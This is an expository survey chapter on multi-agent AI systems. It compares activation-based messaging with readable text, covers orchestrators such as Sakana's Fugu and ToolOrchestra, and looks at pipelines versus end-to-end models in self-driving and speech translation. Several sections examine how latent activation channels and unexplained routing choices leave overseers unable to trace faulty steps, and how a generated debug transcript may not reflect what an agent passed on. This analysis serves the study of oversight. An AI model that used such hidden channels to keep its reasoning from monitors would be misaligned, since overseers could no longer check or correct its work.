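When the agents reasoned in text, replacing their text messages with activations lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. Activation messages helped only when the agents also reasoned in activations, which made their reasoning unreadable too. Agents that reasoned in activations did badly when they sent text messages, but the researchers kept only the last 128 tokens of each message, which may have removed much of the content.

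### Whether the receiver uses the message

A gain from exchanging activations doesn't prove that they told the receiver anything. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested this by giving the receiver a message from an unrelated question, much as an overseer might change the 0.05 in the drug chain. They compared two gains:

- system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message
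- pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with the wrong question's message

They applied the test to LatentMAS and to Cache-to-Cache, an earlier method that trains a converter between two models' caches.

| Method and benchmark | System gain (points) | Pairing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, general knowledge | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache, elementary science | 13.40 | 0.00 |
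| Cache-to-Cache, harder science | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, harder science | 4.86 | 0.60 |

Almost all of the improvement remained when the message was about something else. In Cache-to-Cache, training the converter had apparently improved the receiver regardless of what the sender did. Replacing the sender with stronger models raised the sender's own accuracy by about 30 points but the system's by only 3.5. LatentMAS involves no training, so its gain must have another source, perhaps the additional computation.

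This result weakens the case for these two methods, but Wu and colleagues also built a channel, Draft-KV, that passes the test. The sender writes a draft answer, and a small trained converter passes on the keys and values from that draft. On general-knowledge questions, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights scored 37 percent by itself, 36 percent with mismatched messages, and 78 percent with the right messages from a sender 16 times its size. Activations can therefore carry useful content from one model to another.

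### Do the gains hold across model families?

LatentMAS used copies of the same model, so every agent could use the others' activations directly. Different models represent things differently, so direct transfer between them can fail, even within one family. In *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights had to answer science questions from the cache of the 0.6-billion version. With four options per question, it scored about 24 percent, no better than guessing.

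Khare therefore mixed the two models' caches, with a share θ from the sender and 1 − θ from the receiver. In three of the four pairings, this beat a one-sentence text hint on all four benchmarks. In the fourth, where a 4-billion-weight model informed an 8-billion-weight one, the text hint scored higher on all four, by up to 2 points. The comparison used the best θ for each benchmark, which favours the caches. In one pairing, the first token of the answer arrived up to 12.2 times sooner than with text, but the complete answer only about 1.5 times sooner, because the receiver still had to write it. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the method works only when the two caches have the same dimensions.

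Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained converters between Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested one pair from different families, with a Mistral model sending to a Qwen3 model. When both models were given the question, converted activations did better than text in all six Qwen3 pairs on the three kinds of task used in training. The margin on competition mathematics was 6 to 22 points. On other benchmarks, activations did better on elementary science in every pair, but text did better on general knowledge and, in five of the six pairs, on medical exams.

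The Mistral pair did better than text on all six benchmarks when Qwen3 was given the question. When it wasn't, activations did better than text on the three trained tasks and worse on the other three. Draft-KV covers more pairs, including some with a Llama model, and did better than text in 33 of 35 settings. Gains are therefore possible across model families, but the evidence comes from small open models and mostly involves Qwen.

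Both comparisons also favored activations because the researchers trained a converter to help the receiver answer correctly, but didn't train the text receiver to use the sender's messages. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, two agents each read a supporting document, and a third later answered a question that needed both. In one configuration, the third agent gave the exact answer 56 percent of the time from converted activations and 36 percent when it read all the documents itself. The activations can't have contained more of the evidence than the documents did, so the gain must have come from the training or from the larger sender's own knowledge and processing. A text receiver with equal training might close part of the gap.

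English text also has the practical advantage that any language model can read it. Each activation converter works in one direction between two particular models, so a company that wants ten models to exchange activations freely needs up to 90 converters and has to train more whenever it replaces a model. As long as companies keep mixing models from different suppliers, this advantage may do more to keep messages readable than any concern for oversight.

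### What an overseer loses

If the drug chain passed activations instead of readable messages, the patient might receive the same answer somewhat sooner. The overseer would see only the patient's question, the passage and the final answer. Without the table and the sum, the overseer could not notice that the extraction model had copied the headache row, and a checker that compares tables with passages would not work. Failures would also be harder to trace, since in the tests with artificial failures no model could find the faulty step once the entries recording each component's choice were missing.

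The hidden part of the computation also grows much longer. The hypothetical 60-layer model from the calculation of opaque serial depth has a depth of 5,160 when it writes text. If three agents using this model each take 40 steps in activations before a fourth writes the answer, a path can run through at least 120 passes with no readable text along the way, for a depth of about 620,000.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text version of its work. In the 100 cases they checked by hand, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 where the final answer was right and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. That makes it useful for finding mistakes. But the next agent receives the activations, and the model generates the text separately, using the same material. A hard problem could cause errors in both, so the agreement doesn't establish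 that the text describes what the agent passed on. Writing the text also takes up some of the time saved by passing activations.

Draft-KV keeps more of the record, because its sender has to write a draft before the system can pass on the draft's activations. An overseer can read the draft but can't tell which parts of it the receiver used or what else the activations contained. Someone with access to the weights could also use methods such as the Jacobian lens to recover some of the concepts in a cache. For now, those methods would give the overseer a short list of words instead of a table of exact patient counts.

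## Composite systems and single models on frontier benchmarks

Teams of general models show little advantage over single models in studies that give both the same budget. Developers trying to set records on the hardest benchmarks instead combine the best models available and spend as much as they can afford on computation. Composite systems built this way took the lead on several benchmarks in 2026, but stronger single models often overtook them within months.

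### Training one model to direct others

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. The Conductor has 7 billion weights and was trained to direct much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker model, gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and lists which earlier answers it may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one worker to devise an algorithm and another to read that answer and implement the algorithm in Python.

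Training used reinforcement learning on 960 problems. A plan scored 0 if software couldn't parse it, 0.5 if it was valid but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer. This reward doesn't require readable instructions, but freezing the workers helps keep the meaning of the instructions stable.

The wording of the instructions also affects the results. Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight version that learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the 7-billion-weight version, but the larger version scored higher on programming problems. They attribute the difference to better instructions.

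The Conductor's advantage over its workers depended heavily on how much the workers could reason. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the Conductor scored 66.7 percent and its best worker 46.7 percent under the paper's controlled conditions. When every model had its maximum budget, the scores were 93.3 and 90.8 percent, so the lead shrank from 20 points to 2.5. Tran and Kiela similarly found that teams did best when the single model could hardly reason at all.

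### How Fugu and Fugu-Ultra work

Sakana AI turned this research into two products in June 2026. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes both as language models that direct a pool of stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Users send questions as they would to a single model.

Fugu, the faster product, sends each input to one worker and writes nothing itself. A small added layer converts Fugu's hidden state (its activations at one position) into a score for each worker and uses the scores to select one. In a long task, Fugu chooses again at every turn.

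To train this choice, Sakana ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers. It turned each worker's average score r into a target share:

p(j) = exp(rⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ/τ)

The number τ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on a question, and τ is 0.2. The targets are then 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Fugu is trained to match these shares, so it learns to distinguish a close second from a poor choice. Sakana then tuned Fugu on whole programming tasks with an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly altered versions and combines the most successful.

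Fugu-Ultra, which extends the Conductor, writes a plan of up to five steps, and workers can use tools for as long as needed within a step. Each worker sees its own tool calls, but it can see other workers' actions only through the access list. Sakana separated the workers because otherwise the first one's approach steered all the later ones, a failure it calls orchestration collapse.

Fugu-Ultra leaves a more readable record than Fugu. An overseer with access to Fugu-Ultra's plan can read what each worker had to do and which earlier answers it received. With Fugu, the overseer can see that the question went to Gemini, but the reason for that choice exists only in activations. So even when a system consists of separate models, the reason for its most important decision can be unreadable.

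### Fugu-Ultra against its workers

The scores below are percentages from Sakana AI.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fugu-Ultra | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder contest programming | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
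| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about charts | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| τ³ Banking | Serving bank customers | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Questions about long documents | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
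| MRCRv2 | Retrieval from long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra leads on seven benchmarks, ties on one and trails on three. Its largest leads are in programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, the broadest test of knowledge here, it has practically no lead, and it does slightly worse on both long-document tests.

Some of Fugu-Ultra's advantage comes from choosing a suitable model for each subject. GPT-5.5 is the best single worker, averaging 70.5 over the eleven benchmarks. Using the top worker for each benchmark would give an average of 72.8, and Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4. By this rough measure, about 60 percent of Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5 requires no collaboration between models.

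Collaboration probably accounts for some of the rest. In one Terminal Bench task, Fugu-Ultra prompted GPT-5.5 to set up a server for software packages, and GPT-5.5 reported that the server was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then prompted Opus 4.8 to list everything that might be wrong. Opus found that the successful check had reached a leftover process instead of the new server, and GPT-5.5 used this report to fix its work. An overseer reading the exchange could follow the mistake and the repair. However, Sakana chose the example and does not report how often such checks succeed or do harm.

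All of these results are self-reported. Sakana tested Fugu-Ultra itself but took most of the workers' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran its own system in a deliberately simple harness and compared the result with the developers' reported scores. The compute also wasn't equal, because a workflow can call five workers, each at maximum effort.

Fugu-Ultra's lead on LiveCodeBench depends heavily on which comparison scores are used. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, which introduced a test version in April 2026, gave Fugu-Ultra the same 93.2 percent but listed the older Opus 4.6 at 92.4. In June, Sakana listed the newer Opus 4.8 at only 87.8 because it had switched to scores from the testing company Vals AI. Sakana had also repaired its own copy of the test software, which had been rejecting some valid programs. Against the best comparison score from April,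 Fugu-Ultra's lead would be 0.8 points instead of 4.7.

Other demonstrations in the report are less conclusive than they look. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, but three repeated runs of each system varied by more than that difference. The result was clearer on a classical Japanese task, in which the systems had to write a program that recovers the reading order of letters whose characters are scattered across the page. On 25 pages, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1 and the best single model's scored 0.642.

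Accuracy scores don't show how slow a system is in everyday use. Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calling the system "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and he thought it didn't match Anthropic's Fable 5 in real use. This is one user's impression, but it concerns the comparison Sakana advertised most, with models outside its pool.

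### A small orchestrator with GPT-5 among its tools

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes Orchestrator-8B, a model with 8 billion weights trained to choose among tools and other models. The model scored 37.1 percent on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, while the much larger GPT-5, with a search engine and a code interpreter, scored 35.1 percent.

GPT-5 was also one of Orchestrator-8B's tools, as were three other general models: GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. The remaining tools were one specialised model for code, two for mathematics, web search, local search and the code interpreter. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn when to consult a large one, but not that small models and tools can replace it.

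The comparison models in the paper make this clearer. The table gives their scores on the same exam.

| Model in charge | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | | | 37.1% |

Access to stronger models raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score from 4.7 to 30.6 percent, mainly because it passed much of the work to GPT-5. Training added another 6.5 points. When GPT-5 itself could delegate, its score fell by more than search and code had raised it, because it kept handing questions to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

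When Su and colleagues then gave Orchestrator-8B a pool of models it hadn't been trained with, excluding GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest model in that pool, scored 19.8 percent with search and code. In both cases the system scored about two points higher than the strongest model it could call.

Orchestrator-8B's savings in money and time were larger than its lead in score. Averaged over this exam and FRAMES, it cost 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes per question, compared with 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes for GPT-5 with search and code. Its training reward penalised both cost and time. On a third benchmark, τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2 percent, above the 77.7 percent that Su and colleagues measured for GPT-5 but below the 84.2 percent that OpenAI had published. Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce OpenAI's figure.

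### How long the records lasted

Three benchmarks show composite systems losing a lead, at very different speeds.

| Benchmark | Composite system | Later system sold as one model |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 points, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think: 35 of 42 points, July 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Johan Land's system: 72.9%, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6%, days later |
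| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Google's AI co-mathematician: 48%, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6%, September 2026, on a corrected problem set |

AlphaGeometry, the first in this series of olympiad systems, is the best case for building from narrow parts. DeepMind published it in January 2024, and it solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A language model trained only on artificial geometry proofs suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a rule-based program worked out what followed. The rule-based program could solve 14 of the problems by itself. Neither part could do anything outside geometry, and a person could check every deduction.

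In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although some solutions took days. Gemini Deep Think, one of the general models that reached gold the following year, finished within the contestants' time limit. It replaced separate systems for different branches of mathematics.

A composite system with a proof checker could still match the best general models in the summer of 2025, although it no longer beat them. The start-up Harmonic reported solving the same five problems out of six with a system that combined language models, Lean proofs and a dedicated geometry solver. Its proofs came with a guarantee of correctness that Gemini's lacked.

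ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a few examples. Land, an independent developer, built a system that combined many attempts by general models, so its result is not evidence that narrow components can compete. Gemini 3 Deep Think beat Land's system by almost 12 points within days. A developer who relies on other companies' models can lose a lead this quickly when one of those companies releases a better model.

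The FrontierMath scores aren't directly comparable. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest research-level problems. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Google's system was scored in May, before the correction, so some of its answers marked wrong may have been right. Corrections alone are unlikely to explain a difference of almost 50 points, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of the improvement.

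The label "single model" can also cover systems that combine several attempts or use tools. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel and combining them before it answers, so one network works much like several copies together. FrontierMath's usual set-up lets a model write and run Python programs, so the single model being tested has a tool too. These successions show developers building sampling and combining into their products, much as o1 built in the reasoning that step-by-step prompts used to elicit, but they don't show that one unassisted line of reasoning is enough. The change can still make oversight harder, because Land could read every attempt his system combined, while a Deep Think user sees only what Google chooses to show.

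The April version of Fugu-Ultra scored 54.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, just ahead of Opus 4.6 at 53.4. At the end of May, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 by itself. Sakana added Opus 4.8 to Fugu-Ultra's pool and regained the lead in June with 73.7. Between the two comparisons, the best worker's score rose by 15.8 points, while Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best worker grew by 3.7. A composite system can keep regaining the lead in this way, but most of its progress comes from the developers of its workers.

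### What a scaffold still adds

The harness around a single model can make a much bigger difference than using a team of models. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules by acting. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

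The 37.2-point difference is about eight times Fugu-Ultra's largest lead over its workers. Managing context means deciding what a model keeps from a long history of moves and results. It doesn't divide judgement among several models, so both figures count as single-model results here. How much an overseer gains depends on whether the harness keeps the history as readable notes.

The model's own improvement was even larger. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, the best frontier model scored about half a percent. No scaffold raised a model's score to 62.7 percent that month, and the custom harness might have achieved little with the models available then.

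METR found that the scaffold made hardly any difference on software tasks. Early in 2026 it used Claude and GPT models to compare Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, with its own simpler scaffolds. It measured the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Neither product showed a clear advantage over METR's scaffolds. Agents act over many steps in both the games and the software tasks, so the number of steps can't by itself explain why the results differ. The games may depend more on remembering what earlier moves revealed, while a software project keeps much of its state in files that an agent can reopen.

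Search and code fall between these extremes. In tests by Su and colleagues, they raised GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 11.7 points. A score reported for a model can therefore change by anywhere from zero to more than thirty points depending on the program around it, so a comparison with a composite system means little unless it specifies the program.

### Newer versions and cheaper pools

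Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points after Sakana added newer frontier models to the pool in July. It also claims that the system beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks without using Fable 5. If independent testers confirmed this, it would be better evidence for orchestration than a lead over the workers' old scores, because Fable 5 would be stronger than any model in the pool.

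Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), released in September, makes the bolder claim that Fugu-Ultra no longer depends on the frontier models it directs. According to the product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, version 2 draws on a replaceable pool of open and specialised models. It has the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks and comes first or second on seven. The pool excludes Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were still the current versions in late November 2026.

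One of those five benchmarks is Sakana's own, and the page lists models missing from the pool but not the ones in it. The release announcement still describes the system as orchestrating frontier models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether weaker models together beat stronger ones or whether a few strong models produced most of the results. The label "specialised" doesn't resolve this either, because a language model tuned for programming can usually answer questions about much else.

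Fugu Max, released at the same time, costs $6 per million output tokens, which Sakana AI says is 40 to 60 percent less than Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Sakana also claims the best score on six benchmarks among similarly priced models. Fugu Max's pool includes open models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, but The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu adds Nvidia Nemotron* notes that the partnership announcement included no new benchmark results for the combination.

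A composite system's advantage over single models at a given price may last longer than a lead in top score. A new frontier model can take the top score in a day, but many requests don't need a frontier model, and a system that sends easy requests to cheap models will keep saving money. Orchestrator-8B's costs are stronger evidence for this price advantage than its two-point lead is for higher peak ability.

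### What the workers are

Narrow components contribute little to most of these records, and the ones that remain are tools. Su and colleagues counted how often Orchestrator-8B called each item in its pool and averaged the counts over three benchmarks.

| What it called | Calls per task |
|---|---|
| General language models | 4.6 |
| Search engines and the code interpreter | 3.3 |
| Models specialised in code or mathematics | 0.3 |

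The orchestrator used search and code often, even though its reward penalised the time and money spent on calls. It hardly ever used the specialised models. This is an imperfect test of narrow models, because those in the pool were a generation older than the general ones, and the orchestrator could also call GPT-5 to write code. It might have called a newer mathematics model more often. But the result fits the earlier pattern, in which general models replace the components that make judgements but still call those that retrieve facts or calculate.

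The benchmarks favour breadth as well. Humanity's Last Exam covers chemistry, history and dozens of other subjects, so a component that handles only one of them can't compete on the whole exam. Two narrow parts could hold the geometry record in 2024 because geometry was a bounded task with exact rules. Google's formula for assigning jobs to machines succeeded under similar conditions. Neither result shows that narrow parts could compete on open-ended research or software work, and none of the 2026 systems described here was built entirely from narrow parts.

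Fugu-Ultra doesn't give a developer the legibility of the drug chain. If GPT-5.5 extracted the patient counts and Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, the overseer could read both steps, but Opus might still have answered from memory instead of using the counts.

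## Self-driving cars and speech translation: two long contests between pipelines and end-to-end models

For years, developers have built both pipelines and end-to-end models for self-driving cars and for speech translation, and both designs are still in use. These fields can therefore help show whether developers keep a readable intermediate stage once they know how to train a system without one. Records on AI benchmarks often last only months, which is too short to show this. The readable stages in these two fields are also easy to picture: a list of the objects around a car, or a transcript of what somebody said.

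### Perception, prediction and planning

A classic self-driving system works in three stages. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, divided the work more finely in its early years, with one model to detect pedestrians and another to recognize when a light turned green.

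An end-to-end driving system uses one network to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. The approach dates back to ALVINN, a 1989 research project. When developers train such a network only to produce driving commands, it doesn't have to list objects as an intermediate step.

A mathematical case for keeping the stages came from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both work at Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers. To confirm by testing that a system fails in fewer than 1 scene in 10 million, a developer needs something like 10 million scenes, because a much smaller test would probably contain no failure even if the system were twice as bad. A developer with separate stages can measure more common events and multiply:

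P(danger and miss) = P(danger) × P(miss | danger) ≤ P(danger) × P(miss)

"Danger" means a vehicle is in a dangerous position, and "miss" means the detector overlooks a vehicle. Suppose, with invented figures, that danger occurs in 1 scene in 1,000 and a miss in 1 in 10,000. The car then overlooks a dangerous vehicle in at most 1 scene in 10 million, and perhaps 100,000 scenes are enough to estimate both rates.

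The inequality assumes that the detector is no worse at spotting dangerous vehicles than vehicles in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua find this reasonable because dangerous vehicles are usually close and easy to see. But the detector may miss a lorry lying on its side across the road, even at close range, because it looks unlike most vehicles in the training images. They also extend the method to several nearly independent failures. Three failures that each occur once in a million scenes give a combined rate of about 1.3 in a billion billion. No fleet could check a figure that small, so confidence in it depends on the assumption that the failures are nearly independent.

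Their limit for the whole system has another term:

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure rates) + P(system fails although every module worked)

They treat the last term, which covers events such as a burst tyre, as close to zero. Tesla's objection to pipelines amounts to the claim that this term is large.

Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software. He compares a flock of chickens that wants to cross the road with some geese that want to stay where they are. A perception module could list the birds correctly in both cases, but if its output has no entry for intent, the planner has no reason to treat them differently. He also describes a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane. People make this choice easily,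 but it is hard to program, so Tesla has its network learn such preferences from human driving.

Tesla tries to handle rare events by collecting more data. Elluswamy says its fleet produces 500 years of driving data a day, which Tesla filters for unusual cases. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) doubt that this is enough. They cite public data in which a 2024 version of Tesla's software went around 10 hours between critical interventions, while Mobileye's target is 10 million hours of driving between critical failures. However, a driver may intervene when no crash would have followed.

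Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz then imagine a system that has reached a million hours and has 1,000 rare situations left to fix, each occurring once in a billion hours. A million cars driving an hour a day would meet about one of these situations a day. The developer would have to fix 900 of them to reach the target, which they expect to take around three years. That estimate assumes a steady rate of discovery, but new situations would turn up less often as fewer remained. On the same figures, the job would take a little over six years. As they acknowledge, nobody knows how many such situations there are or how rare each one is.

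### A jointly trained model that still lists objects

Waymo, Tesla's main rival in this argument, has also given up most of the classic pipeline. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the many small modules of the early years "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain, and it recommends fewer, larger models. It also rejects using a single network to go from pixels to steering, on the grounds that such a network is a black box.

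The company described its compromise in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One part of the model quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A second, slower part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this part can signal that the car should turn around even if the lane is physically clear. A third part, the decoder, uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

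The parts exchange embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns, and training adjusts all the parts together. Waymo's model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a fixed, readable form. Waymo uses these outputs to check paths while the car drives, to run simulations efficiently, and to score the system's behaviour during training. A separate layer can reject a proposed path that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law.

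This design avoids the choice between a readable message and a better score, because the system sends both an object list and embeddings. The embeddings can carry information about what Elluswamy's geese intend to do, even if the object list has no entry for intention. But because the embeddings also affect the car's driving, the object list doesn't fully explain what the car does. If the car brakes beside an empty pavement, an engineer can read that the model listed no pedestrian there, but not what in the embeddings made the car brake. The list is a better record of the information available to the safety check. But if the check gets its objects from the same perception component as the planner, a cyclist whom that component overlooks is missing for both.

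A developer may want a readable output even if nobody reads it, because it can help train the network. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a network with a shared body and two outputs, one that controls the car and one that lists what surrounds it. Mobileye automatically generates separate training targets for the list, and these keep its meaning fixed. Training on the list also reduces the amount of driving data the network needs. For example, a network that must list vehicles learns what a tractor looks like from one parked beside the road, before one appears in its lane. A network trained only on steering learns almost nothing from the parked tractor, because it doesn't affect the steering.

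They suspect that Tesla does something similar, since its cars show drivers a picture of surrounding objects and the company bought 2,000 lidar units, presumably to produce training targets. Elluswamy partly confirms this. He acknowledges that an end-to-end system can be hard to debug, but writes that Tesla's network can also produce readable intermediate outputs, including a 3D reconstruction of the scene in about 220 milliseconds. Version 14 of Tesla's software already runs a small model that reasons in words.

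The two companies' public arguments therefore exaggerate how much their systems differ, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues. In that article, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, not whether it has modules. The article also finds a "safety expert" component in a diagram from Wayve, a company that promotes a single network for the whole task. Mobileye divides its system most clearly. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separately developed models for sensing, planning and acting, along with fixed safety rules that are not learned. GM's *Compound AI* proposes keeping end-to-end learning but restoring some structure so that engineers can inspect and validate the system.

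Validation is the reason Waymo gives most often. Its engineers know which objects are in a test scene, so they can check the perception component without running the planner. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He gives no figures. Axios notes that strict safety standards would favour Waymo, which has spent more than 15 years collecting evidence that newer rivals lack.

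### Why the safety figures don't settle it

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, but that figure is based on small numbers. Waymo counts 55 fewer of these crashes, which implies about 3 instead of the 58 expected from the human benchmark.

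Tesla's main self-driving product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a driver who watches the road. Over twelve months in North America, Teslas had one major collision every 5.3 million miles with the system on, and one every 2.2 million when people drove themselves with the safety features active, according to company figures reported by Teslarati (2026). That is 59 percent fewer collisions per mile with the system on.

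| | Waymo | Tesla, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent a crash | The system | The system and a human driver |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Navigation maps |
| Where | Five US metropolitan areas | All types of road in North America |
| What counts | Crashes with an injury | "Major" collisions |
| Compared with | Human drivers on surface streets in the same areas | Teslas driven manually |
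| Reported reduction | 82% | 59% |

Any of these differences could affect the result more than whether the model lists objects. Human supervision may matter most, because Tesla's figure measures the software and an attentive driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Tesla reported no motorway collisions in 41.9 million supervised kilometres in five European countries (EVWire, 2026), compared with about nine expected at the rate for manual driving. The gap is probably not luck, but drivers may have used the system mainly in easy conditions.

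Neither Waymo's nor Tesla's figures are independent. Waymo publishes its data and method and updates its figures in line with federal crash-reporting deadlines, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted its earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles. zecar advises caution about Tesla's European figures until a third party or a regulator has verified them. A letter from Senator Markey's office about Tesla's safety claims cites a Reuters investigation into why the company's AI trainers distrust its statistics. Mobileye's 10 million hours is a target, so it can't be compared with either company's record.

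Waymo also changed its design while it was accumulating those miles, so even its own record covers more than one architecture. The record shows that a car can drive at this level while keeping readable outputs and a separate check, but not that the same car, with the same lidar and maps, would have crashed more often without those two features.

### Recognise, then translate

Speech translation has a simpler pipeline. In a cascade, one model transcribes the speech in the speaker's language and another translates the transcript. A direct model produces the translated text straight from the audio. The transcript is unusually useful for spotting errors, because a speaker who doesn't know the other language can still see that a word was transcribed wrongly.

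Researchers test both designs every year in the shared tasks of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). By 2020 the best direct systems translated English talks into German about as well as the best cascades. A year later, Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues compared strong systems of both kinds in three language pairs and concluded that the gap had closed.

Direct models didn't replace cascades. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) explains why a group in Valencia chose a cascade for the contest in which systems translate while the speaker is still talking. Cascades had performed best in the previous year's campaign, described in *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025), they had done well on a newer benchmark, and they let the group choose each component separately.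 The group also hopes to learn from a strong cascade which audio and text components to merge into a single speech model later. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) lists two more cascades among the 2026 entries, from the NeMo and Pinch-AST teams. These choices show what experienced teams expected to work, not how the systems ranked.

IWSLT 2026 included a related task, judging the quality of speech translations. *HydraQE* (2026) reports that, across language pairs, a model working directly from the original audio outperformed baseline cascades that first transcribed it and then judged the text. The direct model was also simpler and more efficient. But the team built it on a speech-recognition model and took some of its training labels from models that judge text, so its development still relied partly on the components of a cascade.

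### The transcript inside a speech model

A direct model may also transcribe speech internally. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this on speech language models, which accept audio and answer in text. The tasks were question answering and classification, not translation.

The hypothesis concerns tasks where the words alone are enough. If A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, the audio's extra value is

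ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

When this is close to zero, Billa expects a speech model and a cascade to give the same answers and make the same mistakes. To compare them fairly, he tested each open speech model against a cascade that combined the speech recogniser Whisper with the same language model. Otherwise, the two systems may disagree only because their language models reason differently.

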